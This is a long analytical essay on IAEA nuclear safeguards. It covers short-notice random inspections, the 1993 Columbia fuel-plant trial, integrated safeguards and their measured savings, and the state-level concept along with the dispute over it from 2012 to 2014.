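All of this concerns items that are in storage when the inspector arrives. At a fuel plant, much of the material arrives and leaves between visits. The plant receives cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, converts the contents to oxide powder, presses the powder into pellets, loads the pellets into rods and bundles the rods into assemblies, which it ships to reactors. The IAEA usually checks the whole stock once a year, and more material can pass through the plant in that year than is in process at any one time.

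An operator could leave a delivery out of the records, put dummy assemblies among the real ones, or borrow assemblies from another plant so that inspectors count them twice. On scheduled visits between the yearly checks, inspectors can check only what is present that day, so an operator who knows the dates can do all the cheating between visits. The IAEA could station an inspector at the plant permanently, but that is expensive. It could also prevent borrowing by inspecting several plants at the same time, but that requires many inspectors.

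Short-notice random inspections are a cheaper alternative. *Some remarks relating to Short Notice Random Inspection (SNRI)* (Murphey, Emeigh and Lessler, 1991) describes them as a way for the IAEA to verify shipments and receipts validly without a resident inspector. The idea came from work on enrichment plants in the early 1980s, when a group of governments and inspectorates agreed on unannounced access to the centrifuge halls. The IAEA must normally give a week's notice of a routine inspection at a low-enriched uranium plant, but comprehensive agreements allow it to carry out some without notice.

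Random visits alone would not let inspectors draw conclusions about material they never saw. Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues (1994), in *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification*, set three conditions:

- Every item must have a chance of selection, so the operator has to keep each one at the plant for an agreed time after declaring it.
- The operator must declare what each item contains before knowing which items the inspectors will measure.
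- The operator must be unable to change an item after learning that inspectors have picked it.

The advance declaration is essential because a cheating operator who could fill in the records after the inspectors arrived would record the true contents of whatever was still in the building and falsify only the entries for items that had already gone. Declaring in advance forces the operator to commit to a false entry while the item could still be sampled. If the items inspectors measure match their declarations, this is evidence that the other declarations are also true, including those for items that came and went while no inspector was there.

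### The 1993 trial in South Carolina

Eberhard and Kessler (1990), in *Short Notice Random Inspections*, linked the IAEA's interest in such inspections to the limits of a budget with zero real growth. By then the agency was studying their use at Canadian reactors that refuel while running and at an American fuel plant. In the best-documented trial, inspectors made eight unannounced visits to the Westinghouse fuel plant in Columbia, South Carolina, from March to August 1993.

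Every day, Westinghouse staff declared the plant's new cylinders and assemblies on what the IAEA called a mailbox, an ordinary desktop computer locked in a sealed aluminium box. The keyboard was inside the box so that nobody at the plant could alter earlier entries. Staff submitted data on floppy disks through a slot and also faxed it to Vienna. Over six months the mailbox recorded about 2,700 transactions involving about 1,000 assemblies. Staff made about 80% of the entries for assemblies one day after the event, and most of the rest after a weekend.

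On arrival, inspectors opened the box, copied the entries and worked out which items should still be at the plant. At an average visit, about 160 assemblies were in stock, and about 24 of them were still within the agreed holding time. Inspectors checked the identity of those 24, tested about three with a gamma-ray detector and took more precise measurements of about two with a neutron instrument. Each visit lasted two or three days.

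Fishbone and colleagues concluded that the daily declarations and the unannounced visits were both practical at a large fuel plant. But the plant could not keep to the planned holding times, which were seven days per assembly until June and four days after that, because production needs came first. Over the whole trial, about 20% of the assemblies it packed had been there for four days or less, and about 40% for seven days or less. An assembly that leaves early is less likely to be present when inspectors come.

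The trial tested procedures, and its chance of detecting a diversion was probably low. If the eight visits fell on random days, an assembly that stayed for seven days had about a 27% chance of being there when a visit began. A typical assembly for a large reactor contains around 18 kg of uranium-235, so an operator would need about five dummies to divert one SQ. If the dummies were spread over the six months and inspectors measured five of the 24 available assemblies each time, they had about a 25% chance of finding at least one dummy. An operator who completed all five on the same day could cut this to about 19%, because a visit would have to fall in that week.

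Fishbone and colleagues accepted that the detection probability might be small, but argued that random visits were still better than the same number of scheduled ones, which left some transfers with no chance of inspection. This seems right, because an operator who knows the schedule can reduce a 25% risk to zero.

### What the visits saved, and what they cost

Random inspections are now typical for checking deliveries to plants that use natural, depleted or low enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's guide. It is much harder to say how many visits they saved. *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (Cooley, Khlebnikov and colleagues, 2022) lists wider use of random inspections among the reasons inspectors spent fewer days in some states with large nuclear programmes. The paper also found no evidence that anyone had systematically recorded the savings from this or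 the IAEA's other efficiency measures.

The clearest figures come from a model of an enrichment plant. In *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006) calculated how many random visits inspectors would need for about a 50% chance of detecting the diversion of one SQ. The number depended on how long the operator held each cylinder.

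| Random visits a year | Holding time for each cylinder | Days per visit | Inspection days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 days | 5 | 30 |
| 10 | 20 days | 3 | 30 |
| 14 | 14 days | 3 | 42 |
| 18 | 11 days | 2 | 36 |

In every row, the number of visits multiplied by the holding time is about 200. The IAEA can therefore make half as many visits if the operator holds material for twice as long. This shifts part of the burden to the operator, who has to store more stock and wait longer to use or sell it. The number of inspection days would also fall by less than the number of visits, because each visit takes longer when there are fewer of them. Boyer and colleagues thought that 10 to 14 visits a year would be acceptable to both sides.

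The proposal was for 14 random visits a year plus the annual stock check, at a time when the IAEA was making as many as 17 to 21 visits a year to such plants. The saving would have been modest, but inspectors could also have checked for secret enrichment of extra uranium from undeclared feed, which the existing visits missed.

For this extra task, Boyer and colleagues assumed that an operator secretly used a fifth of the plant's capacity and needed 19 days to produce one SQ. Inspectors would need 13 random visits a year for a 50% chance of arriving on one of those days. If the plant were twice as large, a fifth of its capacity would produce one SQ in about 10 days, and inspectors would need about 24 visits. So inspectors have to sample more days as a plant grows, just as they have to sample more cans, if the size of a violation stays the same.

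Operators of fuel plants also have to send declarations promptly, usually on the same day. They need separate storage for material during its holding time, which is cheaper to design into a plant than to add later. They also have to be ready at any moment to provide lists and escort inspectors. At Columbia, staff took about an hour and a quarter to produce the stock lists, and inspectors took about three hours after arriving to identify the assemblies they would check. The mailbox records did not always match the plant's lists or the items on the floor, because material was moving, some items were hard to reach, and the data and software had faults. Inspectors had to sort out these mismatches before treating any as suspicious.

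The IAEA's main practical difficulty is arriving without warning. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification*, a later paper on the Columbia trial, reports that most of the inspectors came straight from Canada, where the IAEA has a regional office. Surprise visits are harder to arrange where inspectors need a new visa each time, or where the plant is far from other inspection work.

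### Keeping the date unpredictable

An operator may be able to work out the schedule even if nobody discloses it. Visa applications, hotel bookings and requests for site passes can all reveal an upcoming visit. Inspectors' habits, such as never returning within a week of the last visit or avoiding public holidays, can also make visits easier to predict.

A fixed number of visits is also a problem. If the operator knows that the IAEA makes exactly eight random visits a year, and the eighth takes place in September, the operator can cheat for the rest of the year without risking another visit. The IAEA could avoid this by deciding at random each day whether to send inspectors, with a chance of 8 in 365. The operator could then learn nothing from one visit about when the next will come. But the number of visits would vary, typically between about five and eleven a year, which makes it harder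 to plan staff and travel. A solution that is easier to plan is to schedule eight visits and keep a few more in reserve, so that the operator can never be sure that the last one has happened.

### How random visits deter

Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty have analysed these problems as inspection games. In these game-theory models, an inspector with limited resources faces someone who decides whether, where and when to break a rule. An IAEA manual on safeguards statistics also has a section on game-theoretic results for sampling.

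In the simplest case, an inspector can visit only one of two plants. If the inspector always goes to the larger plant, a violator will use the smaller one and face no risk. If the inspector tosses a coin, the violator faces a 50% risk at either plant, and the inspector does no more work.

Whether a 50% risk is enough depends on what the violator stands to gain and lose. Call the gain from an undetected violation g, the loss from getting caught c, and the detection probability p. A violator who weighs these up will comply if the expected loss is larger than the expected gain:

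p × c > (1 − p) × g

This is the same as p > g/(g + c). If the loss from getting caught is four times the gain from success, any detection probability above 20% deters. If the loss and the gain are equal, inspectors need more than 50%, and if the loss is only a ninth of the gain, they need more than 90%.

Nobody can measure what a bomb is worth to a government, and the IAEA does not decide the penalty. Its Board of Governors can report a state to the UN Security Council, whose members may not agree on what to do. Any sampling plan may fail to deter a state that expects only a reprimand or has already decided to leave the treaty. The model does explain why the IAEA can safely publish its sampling formula and usual detection probabilities. Knowing the odds can still deter violators, as long as they don't know which cans the inspectors will open or what day they will come.

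## Fewer visits to reactors: integrated safeguards since 2001

Random visits changed the timing of inspections at fuel plants, but at power reactors, which are far more numerous, the IAEA found a way to inspect less often. Since 2001 it has made fewer routine visits to states that first let it search for undeclared nuclear activity, if it found none. It calls this reduced set of checks integrated safeguards.

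The change was a response to the additional protocol. When the Board of Governors approved the model protocol in 1997, the IAEA took on a great deal of new work on top of its existing work. Several governors said at the same meeting that combining the old and new work should be a priority. Member states had wanted savings for years. According to *Proactive or Reactive* (Mayhew 2023), many of them objected in 1993 that the agency's advisers had proposed ways to strengthen safeguards but no concrete ways to make them cheaper. Mayhew thinks the IAEA's staff also saw that they could not keep doing both sets of checks in full.

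The board accepted the new framework in 2002 with little discussion. The framework needed no new legal powers, because comprehensive safeguards agreements already required the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards.

### What a state gives and what it gets

The exchange has four steps.

1. The state brings an additional protocol into force, which gives the IAEA more information and access.
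2. The IAEA continues all its routine inspections and adds the search for undeclared activity. Analysts review everything the agency knows about the state, and inspectors visit places that raise questions.
3. If the IAEA has resolved every inconsistency and found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, it draws the broader conclusion that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use.
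4. The IAEA works out a lighter inspection plan with the state and puts it into effect.

A state therefore faces several years of heavier scrutiny before any relief. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear policy analyst, wrote in 2016 that the IAEA usually needed four to ten years to reach the broader conclusion after a state concluded its protocol. Slovenia sent its first declaration in 2001 and came under integrated safeguards in September 2005. Japan, which has a much larger nuclear industry, took about as long.

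Some later countries waited longer for the broader conclusion. Morocco's protocol entered into force in 2011, and the IAEA first drew the conclusion for 2024. The United Arab Emirates had a protocol from 2010 but got its first broader conclusion for 2022. The IAEA has since started integrated safeguards there, according to Virgin Radio Dubai's *UAE nuclear facilities used for "peaceful purposes," report concludes*.

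The scrutiny can reveal problems. In 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers. South Korea had also separated a little plutonium in the 1980s. The IAEA investigated and did not draw the broader conclusion until 2008.

Moving from the broader conclusion to integrated safeguards can take time too. In 2018, 70 states had the broader conclusion but only 67 were under integrated safeguards. The other three were Jordan, Liechtenstein and Turkey. Before the IAEA can reduce its visits, it may have to test the new measures in the country and agree on practical arrangements, such as how inspectors will get into a plant without notice.

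### What changes at a light-water reactor

*The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes two main ways a state could misuse a power reactor. It could remove fuel, or put undeclared uranium in or around the core to make extra plutonium. Either way, it would then have to process the used fuel or uranium in a reprocessing plant to get plutonium for a bomb.

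From the late 1980s the IAEA followed rules called the Safeguards Criteria, which specified how often inspectors should visit each type of facility and what they should do there. The rules assumed that any state might already have the means to turn diverted material into a bomb, including a secret reprocessing plant, so the IAEA aimed to detect any diversion of plutonium in used fuel within three months (the "timeliness goal"). Inspectors checked each reactor's whole stock of fuel once a year and returned every quarter to make sure that no used fuel had disappeared.

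Once the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion for a state, it considers a secret reprocessing plant there less likely. Without such a plant, a state that removed used fuel would have to build one before it could extract the plutonium, which would take time and give the IAEA another chance to notice. The IAEA therefore extends the timeliness goal for used fuel to one year. Inspectors still do the annual stock check, but they replace the quarterly visits with much less frequent random ones.

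Suppose a state has 20 light-water reactors. Under the old rules, inspectors make 80 visits a year. Under integrated safeguards, they visit each reactor once a year, and if each also has a one-in-five chance of a random visit, they make about four more visits. The total falls to about 24, a 70% reduction.

Inspection days fall by less, because the annual check is the longest visit. If it takes six PDI and each of the other visits takes one, the total falls from 180 PDI to 124, or by 31%.

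The argument for longer intervals between inspections is much weaker at plants with separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A state that took either material would not need a reprocessing plant, so it could make a bomb much sooner. The IAEA still concentrates its inspections on these materials and has cut visits mainly at reactors and plants that handle low-enriched uranium.

### How much it saved

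In a 2004 article in a European safeguards journal, Xerri and Nackaerts estimated the saving at about 5% of all PDI, and about 20% of PDI at reactors and low-enriched fuel plants. If the whole saving came from these facilities, they had previously accounted for only a quarter of all PDI. Even a large cut at reactors therefore had a limited effect on the total, because most inspection days went to other facilities.

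Cooley and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the end of quarterly visits had saved "several hundred days of inspection" at light-water reactors alone. This is plausible, because under the assumptions above the change would save 2.8 PDI per reactor a year, or 420 PDI across 150 reactors. An inspector spends roughly 50 days a year in the field, so that is the work of eight or nine inspectors, or somewhat more counting travel.

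In 2014, the IAEA compared how much nuclear material different groups of states had with how much of the safeguards budget it spent on them.

| Group of states, 2014 | States | Share of nuclear material | Share of safeguards budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under integrated safeguards | 53 | 75% | about 50% |
| With a protocol but no broader conclusion | 54 | about 2% | about 8% |
| With a comprehensive agreement only | 55 | 2% | more than 20% |

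The IAEA presented these figures as a sign of greater efficiency, but they are weak evidence for it. States under integrated safeguards include most of the large nuclear power producers. Their material is mostly plutonium in used fuel, which takes little work per SQ under any rules. The group with only a comprehensive agreement included Iran, Argentina and Brazil, which all have enrichment plants. The shares would have differed even if the IAEA had inspected every state in the same way. A better test would compare the same states before and after they came under integrated safeguards, but the IAEA has not published the figures needed to do this for all of them.

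### Gastelum's regression

In 2024, Zoe Gastelum of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States tried to measure the effect statistically. She applied a linear regression to the IAEA's published yearly totals from 1980 to 2022. This method estimates how PDI changes with each of several variables while the others stay the same. She used four variables to represent the growing workload, three to represent changes meant to reduce it, and the year to allow for a steady trend.

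| Variable | Estimated effect on PDI |
|---|---|
| States under integrated safeguards | about 176 fewer for each additional state |
| Additional protocols in force | more, by a similar amount for each protocol |
| Enrichment and reprocessing plants | more |
| Remote data streams from instruments | slightly more for each stream |
| Nuclear material in SQs | no clear effect |
| Total number of facilities | no clear effect |
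| Extrabudgetary spending | no clear effect |
| Year | no clear effect |

Gastelum then removed the weakest variables one at a time. In the simplest version, only integrated safeguards, additional protocols and the year remained, and PDI rose with the year. The estimate for integrated safeguards was negative in every version and highly statistically significant.

She concluded that a protocol adds inspection work at first, but that integrated safeguards later save as much work as it added, perhaps more. She therefore recommended that the large contributors lift the zero-growth policy so that the IAEA could hire and train the staff needed to reach the broader conclusion in more states.

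Integrated safeguards plausibly reduced inspection days, but a saving of 176 PDI per state each year is too large to believe. In 2022, 69 states were under integrated safeguards, so the total saving would have been about 12,000 PDI a year. All IAEA verification in 2018 took 13,611.5 calendar-days, including travel and rest, so the number of PDI must have been lower. If the estimate were right, the IAEA would have needed roughly twice as many inspection days without integrated safeguards. The estimate is also about twenty times the 5% saving that Xerri and Nackaerts described.

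The saving also could not be spread evenly, because the 69 states include places like Monaco and Palau, where the IAEA had hardly any inspections to cut. If it saved nothing in half of the states, it would have had to save about 350 PDI in each of the others.

The estimate for additional protocols has the same problem. If each protocol added about 176 PDI until the state came under integrated safeguards, the 54 states that were waiting in 2014 would have taken up about 9,500 PDI, most of the IAEA's inspection work. But those states accounted for about 8% of its safeguards budget.

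A likely explanation is that the two variables rose together. Both were zero until the late 1990s and then climbed for two decades, because every state under integrated safeguards must first have a protocol. A regression can separate their effects only from years when one grew faster than the other. When there are few such years, it often produces two large estimates with opposite signs that mostly cancel out. Here the estimates were similar in size, so a state that went through the whole process would change the total by almost nothing.

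The analysis also had only 43 years of data for eight variables, and integrated safeguards existed in just 22 of those years. Many other things changed during that time. For example, test runs began at a large reprocessing plant in Japan, and inspectors did extra inspections in Iran. Including the year as a variable removes a straight-line trend, but not these irregular changes. Gastelum had no data on individual states, so she could not check whether PDI fell in a state after it came under integrated safeguards.

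She repeated the analysis with the number of inspections in place of PDI. With all the variables included, integrated safeguards had no clear effect, and additional protocols now seemed to reduce inspections. When she left out the variables for the growing workload, each additional state under integrated safeguards was associated with about ten fewer inspections a year, but this version explained little of the variation. The check gives little support to the main result, though the two measures need not move together, since a single inspection can take one PDI or twenty.

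The direct estimates are therefore the better guide. The changes at reactors are consistent with a saving of several hundred PDI a year, but not with one of 12,000.

### Why the saving doesn't repeat

The IAEA can replace the quarterly visits to a reactor only once. Each new reactor still needs an annual check, so the workload starts growing again from a lower level.

How long the saving lasts depends on the rate of growth. The number of power reactors under safeguards rose by only 3% between 2014 and 2018. At that rate, growth would take about thirty years to use up a 20% saving. If the workload doubled every two years, the same saving would last less than eight months.

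Most of the benefit also came early, because many of the states with the largest nuclear industries joined in the first ten years. Japan came under integrated safeguards in 2004, and by the end of 2010 Canada, South Korea and the main nuclear power producers among the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states had followed. The 53 states that had joined by 2014 held three-quarters of all the material under safeguards. States that had not yet earned the broader conclusion held only about 4%. Nearly all the rest was in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and in India, Israel and Pakistan, whose current agreements do not allow integrated safeguards.

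Between 2014 and 2022 another 16 states joined, most of them with little nuclear material. The budget savings over a similar period were modest. Going by the yearly figures that Cooley and colleagues compiled, the IAEA spent about €640 of its regular budget per SQ on safeguards in 2010 and €660 in 2019. Prices in the euro area rose by about 12% over those nine years, so the real cost per SQ fell by about 8%. Part of that fall probably came from the growing share of used fuel, which would have lowered the average cost anyway.

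By Gastelum's count, only 11 of the states that had a protocol but no broader conclusion in 2022 had significant nuclear activities. Another 26 had little or no nuclear material. Morocco, which has a research reactor, has since received the conclusion. Argentina and Brazil would probably offer larger savings, but they do not qualify without an additional protocol. In June 2026 the EU told the board that 75 states had the broader conclusion, the same number as for 2024, while the number with a protocol still under evaluation had risen from 61 to 63.

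For many of the states in the queue, the evaluation will take more effort than the IAEA ever saves on inspections. Suppose the extra scrutiny takes 40 PDI a year for six years in the country with 20 reactors. Integrated safeguards then save 56 PDI a year there, which makes up for the extra 240 PDI in a little over four years. In a country with one reactor, even 10 extra PDI a year for six years would take 21 years to make up. In a country without reactors or fuel plants, integrated safeguards save almost nothing.

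The IAEA still has good reason to evaluate these states, because it wants to know whether they have secret programmes. But potential savings are a poor reason to hire people to do it. The analysts in Vienna also have to review the evidence again every year, even after a state has the broader conclusion.

### When a state loses the broader conclusion

If the IAEA can't reconfirm the broader conclusion for a state, it can vouch only for the material the state has declared. It also loses its reason for the longer timeliness goal, because it can no longer assume that the state has no secret reprocessing plant.

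In the example with 20 reactors, returning to the old rules would require 56 more visits a year. The IAEA might manage that for one state, but it would probably have to investigate the suspected activity at the same time, and it may already have assigned the inspectors freed by the reduced schedule to other work. New recruits need six months of introductory training. An agency that relies on reduced inspections therefore needs spare capacity in case it has to return to the full schedule, and a flat budget makes that capacity hard to keep.

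Withdrawing the conclusion would also publicly signal distrust, and the state would probably protest. Former diplomats in Vienna have said that the IAEA is unlikely to revoke it once granted. If they are right, the annual review offers less protection than it seems to, because deciding against a state would bring the IAEA both a political dispute and a larger workload.

### Does wider access make up for fewer visits?

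With annual checks, a state could remove used fuel the day after an inspection and have most of a year before inspectors looked again, compared with three months at most under the old rules. Seals and cameras would still record what happened, but inspectors might not see the evidence until much later, unless the instruments sent their data to Vienna or a random visit came in time.

The IAEA answers that the fuel is useless for a bomb without a reprocessing plant, and that the additional protocol gives it a much better chance of finding one. Its report for 2018 says that inspections at declared sites can be less intensive because the agency has more assurance about the state as a whole. The case of Iraq partly supports this argument, because more frequent visits to its declared fuel would not have revealed the enrichment programme it was hiding elsewhere.

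Whether the exchange reduces the risk depends on two probabilities. Suppose the IAEA has a 90% chance of noticing missing fuel before the state can use it, and a 10% chance of finding a secret reprocessing plant in time. If the two are independent, the state escapes detection in 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, of cases. If fewer visits lower the chance of noticing missing fuel to 70%, the IAEA needs a 70% chance of finding the plant in time to keep the state's chance of escape at 9%, because 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09.

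The IAEA can use its visits and measurements to estimate its chance of noticing missing fuel. Nobody can estimate the chance of finding a secret plant as confidently, because that depends on how well the state hides it. If the IAEA wrongly concludes that a state has no secret plant, it also visits that state's reactors less often, so the same mistake weakens its checks for both secret plants and missing fuel. This is a reason to keep random visits even in states that seem entirely trustworthy.

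It has also become harder for outsiders to judge how well the exchange works. Olli Heinonen (2017), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, complained in *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* that the agency's annual implementation report now gave less information about whether inspectors had met their goals and more about money. He attributed some of the change to the move to integrated safeguards. According to the summary published by FDD (2017), a Washington think tank where he was an adviser, the report no longer showed whether the IAEA had met its minimum goals for quantity and timeliness at individual facilities and in each state. Under the old rules, a government on the board could see how often inspectors had fallen short. With less of that information, it has to rely more on the IAEA's own judgement that fewer visits were enough.

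## Plans fitted to each state, and the dispute of 2012 to 2014

Under integrated safeguards, the IAEA still planned its inspections from the Safeguards Criteria, its uniform rules for each type of facility, and relaxed them for states that had earned the broader conclusion. In the 2010s it began instead to work out how a particular state could get material for a bomb, and then choose checks that would detect an attempt. The IAEA calls the plan of checks for one state as a whole a state-level approach, and the general idea the state-level concept. In 2012 the concept set off a dispute with Russia and other members that has never fully ended.

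### From a checklist to a plan

According to Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, many inspectors used the criteria as a checklist. IAEA staff had written them in the 1980s by working out how someone might divert material from each type of plant, and how long it would take to make the material usable in a bomb. But the criteria listed only what inspectors had to do, not why. The IAEA admitted in 2014 that this had put the focus on completing the listed activities instead of achieving their purpose.

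The criteria did not account for a state's technical abilities, so a country that had never processed used fuel got the same visits to its reactors as one with decades of experience.

A team in Vienna called a state evaluation group writes the state-level approach for each state. For states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, this work has six stages.

1. The team lists the technically plausible paths by which the state could get one SQ of material usable in a bomb. This is called acquisition path analysis. Each path is a chain of steps, some at declared plants and some at secret ones. The analysis stops at the material and does not cover building the bomb itself.
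2. It estimates how long each step, and so each path, would take that state.
3. It sets a technical objective for each step, such as detecting the removal of used fuel from a reactor.
4. It ranks the objectives. An objective ranks higher if the path is short, if the material is close to usable in a bomb, if the same step appears on several paths, or if the IAEA has a good way of detecting it.
5. It chooses checks for each objective. Where possible it names more than one, so that planners can compare their costs.
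6. It turns the result into a plan of work for the year.

Several levels of managers and a committee review the document before the head of the safeguards department approves it. The IAEA discusses the inspections with the state but does not show it the whole plan.

### An invented state

Renis, Radecki and Morizot (2016) applied this process to one state as a case study in *Developing a State-Level Safeguards Approach*. A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how the process differs from uniform rules.

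Suppose a state with the broader conclusion has four power reactors, a uranium conversion plant, and a research reactor. Hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling radioactive material, stand next to the research reactor. The cells are too small for fuel from the power reactors, but technicians could use them to extract plutonium from small pieces of irradiated uranium, called targets.

| Path | Main steps | Time needed |
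|---|---|---|
| Used fuel | Build a secret reprocessing plant, remove fuel from a power reactor, extract the plutonium | 40 months |
| Research reactor | Divert uranium from the conversion plant, make targets in a secret workshop, irradiate them in the research reactor, extract the plutonium in the hot cells | 21 months |
| Enrichment | Develop centrifuges, build a secret plant, enrich uranium diverted from the conversion plant | 8 years |

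The IAEA now sorts paths into three bands: near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) and long term (five years or more). The research reactor path is therefore near term and gets the most attention. The used fuel path is medium term. The enrichment path is long term, so the IAEA might do little more than check now and then whether the state is learning to build centrifuges.

The IAEA also sets a coverage goal for each path, and performance targets for the individual steps that together meet the goal. It keeps its instructions for setting the targets internal. If the goal were the chance of catching at least one step, and the steps were independent, planners could calculate it like this:

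chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

Each p is the chance of detecting one step. Suppose the IAEA wants a 90% chance of detecting a state that takes the research reactor path. It might have a 50% chance of noticing the missing uranium, 10% of finding the secret workshop, 60% of noticing targets in the reactor and 50% of noticing work in the hot cells. The state would then escape detection in 9% of cases (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5).

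The planners can meet the same goal in other ways. If the hot cells were hard to inspect and the chance of detection there fell to 20%, they could make up for it by raising the chance at the reactor to 73%. This lets them direct effort to the places that cost least to inspect.

The yearly visits might then look like this:

| Place | Uniform rules | Fitted plan |
|---|---|---|
| Four power reactors | 16 | 5 |
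| Research reactor and hot cells | 4 | 10 |
| Conversion plant | 4 | 4 |
| Places with no declared material | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 21 |

Integrated safeguards would already have removed the 11 visits to the power reactors. The path analysis adds six visits to the research reactor, where this state has its quickest way to a bomb.

A neighbour that is identical except that it has no hot cells would have to build a secret reprocessing plant to use the research reactor path. That would take at least 41 months even if it irradiated the targets in the meantime, so the path is medium term for this state. If the IAEA sets a goal of 50% for such paths, it can accept a 20% chance of noticing targets in the reactor, and four visits there might be enough. Both states get 24 visits a year under uniform rules, but fitted plans give the first state 21 and its neighbour 15.

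This saves effort only if the IAEA is right about the neighbour. If the neighbour has hot cells that the IAEA doesn't know about, it is on a 21-month path with checks designed for a much slower one. Underestimating what a state can do weakens the checks on every step of the path at once. Uniform rules waste visits on states that could not use the material, but they don't depend on judging what each state can do.

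### What may count

The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) lists six "state-specific factors" that the agency takes into account:

- the type of safeguards agreement, and whether the state has the broader conclusion
- its nuclear industry and related technical abilities
- the technical abilities of the national or regional authority that keeps its nuclear accounts
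- whether the IAEA can use certain methods there, such as unannounced visits or cameras that send data to Vienna
- how well the state and the IAEA cooperate
- the IAEA's experience of inspecting there

The IAEA may not take political considerations into account, and its path analysis may not include a judgement about whether the state wants a bomb. That seems to rule out considering a state's alliances, its form of government or its quarrels with its neighbours. Motive is probably one of the better clues to which states will try to build a bomb, so leaving it out makes the analysis less useful. But an inspectorate that ranked its members by motive would soon lose the cooperation of those ranked near the top.

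The second factor determines which paths are on the list. The others mostly affect which checks the IAEA uses and how often it uses them. Jill Cooley, a former IAEA safeguards planner whom Mayhew quotes, pointed out that poor cooperation does not change a state's paths to a bomb, so it does not change the objectives.

Three of the factors caused arguments. Some governments thought that judging the national authority would count against developing countries, and one government about to come under integrated safeguards feared losing its broader conclusion. Others doubted that anyone could measure cooperation or experience objectively. In 2014 the IAEA gave examples that were easier to check. For cooperation, it would look at whether the state sent its reports on time, issued visas, let inspectors in and answered questions. For experience, its examples included murky fuel ponds, power cuts,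 delays in shipping samples and unresolved anomalies.

These examples answer part of the objection. Anyone can count late reports, but the IAEA did not say how many would justify an extra inspection.

### Why the dispute broke out in 2012

The IAEA had used the term "state-level concept" since its annual safeguards report for 2004, and nobody on the board seriously challenged it until June 2012. Mayhew, who interviewed former officials and diplomats, thinks several factors combined to prompt the challenge.

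In 2010 Herman Nackaerts, then head of the safeguards department, called in a speech for plans that made better use of information about each state. The IAEA had been writing plans for individual states since 2001, but the speech made the practice sound new. The IAEA's staff, known as the secretariat, were also using the phrase "information-driven safeguards", which some members took to mean that foreign intelligence would steer the inspections. In June 2011 the board found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement, relying largely on American intelligence. The next annual report described the state-specific factors and evaluation groups in more detail, and some governments felt that the secretariat had introduced a new system without asking them.

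At the General Conference in September 2012, Russia accused the secretariat of making decisions about safeguards "behind closed doors". The conference asked the director general for a report.

The critics mainly worried that judgement would replace equal treatment. Under the old rules, a government could compare its inspections with another country's and see whether the IAEA was treating them alike. With fitted plans, it would have to accept that any difference came from a technical analysis it could not read.

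They also worried about where the information came from. Grigory Berdennikov, who represented Russia on the board, complained in 2014 that members were expected to "simply trust the Secretariat's choice of information". He feared that the IAEA would become a supranational body that collected and analysed intelligence.

Finally, they asked what legal basis the IAEA had for this. Some suspected that it wanted to use the powers of the additional protocol in states that had never signed one.

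Russia had little to fear for its own plants, because the IAEA inspects only a few selected facilities in the recognised nuclear-weapon states. It was more likely concerned about how the IAEA would treat other countries and who controlled the secretariat.

### The secretariat's replies

The August 2013 report did not settle the dispute. It was 11 pages long and covered only states with comprehensive agreements. Diplomats told Mayhew that one senior official said at the board meeting that the state-level concept differed from integrated safeguards, while another said they were the same. The General Conference told the director general to produce a second document.

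Tero Varjoranta, who took over the safeguards department that October, spent much of the next year consulting members. The secretariat collected their questions, held six technical meetings between January and July 2014, and published a supplementary document of about 60 pages in August.

The IAEA replied that the concept gave it no new legal rights and put no new legal duties on states. It said it would use additional protocol measures only where a protocol was in force. It also pointed out that comprehensive agreements already required it to concentrate on material that was nearly usable in a bomb, and to take account of a state's nuclear industry and accounting system when planning inspections.

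Laura Rockwood, a lawyer who had worked on safeguards at the IAEA, defended the state-level concept in a 2014 article for the Arms Control Association. According to Mayhew, she argued that the early focus on declared plants was more a matter of practice than of law. If she is right, the IAEA needed no new authority to look at a state as a whole. Valery Bytchkov, a safeguards specialist whom Mayhew interviewed, disagrees. He thinks that the agreement's general provisions support the concept, but that its detailed procedures were built around individual facilities, and that this is why the IAEA needed the additional protocol.

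The two views conflict less than they seem to, because both accept that the IAEA may consider the whole state when it decides how to use its existing powers. Bytchkov's argument concerns whether those powers are enough to find secret plants. The text of the agreements clearly supports the secretariat's position on the narrower question of whether the IAEA may inspect one state's reactor more often than another's.

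The secretariat said that it would treat states equally by using the same objectives and procedures for every state with the same type of agreement. The critics wanted a different kind of equality. In the invented example, uniform rules give both states 24 visits, but the state with hot cells has a faster path to a bomb and no greater risk of being caught. Fitted plans give the two states different numbers of visits so that a path of a given length carries a similar risk of being caught in either state. That kind of equality is more useful for an inspectorate that exists to detect bomb programmes, but the older kind had the advantage that outsiders could check it by counting visits.

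The IAEA publishes its sampling formula, but it has good reason to keep the plans secret. A state that read its own plan would learn which paths the IAEA watched least.

On intelligence, the secretariat said that the overwhelming majority of its information would still come from the states themselves and from its own work. It would check anything from other sources and, where appropriate, ask the state concerned about it. Mayhew defends the IAEA's record by noting that in the early 2000s it quickly found that information the United States had used to justify invading Iraq was "not authentic". That is good evidence that the IAEA can stand up to a powerful member, but it doesn't answer Berdennikov's complaint, because members still can't see how the secretariat weighs the information it receives.

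The secretariat also limited the change by keeping the old criteria as the main basis for checks at declared plants in states without the broader conclusion. The states with the most reason to fear being singled out would therefore keep something close to the uniform rules. The IAEA would use its new freedom mainly in states it already trusted.

### What the members settled

Critics received the second document much better than the first. In September 2014 the board took note of it, and the General Conference adopted a resolution repeating that the concept created no additional rights or obligations. The 2013 resolution had added language on non-discrimination and on keeping voluntary measures separate from obligatory ones.

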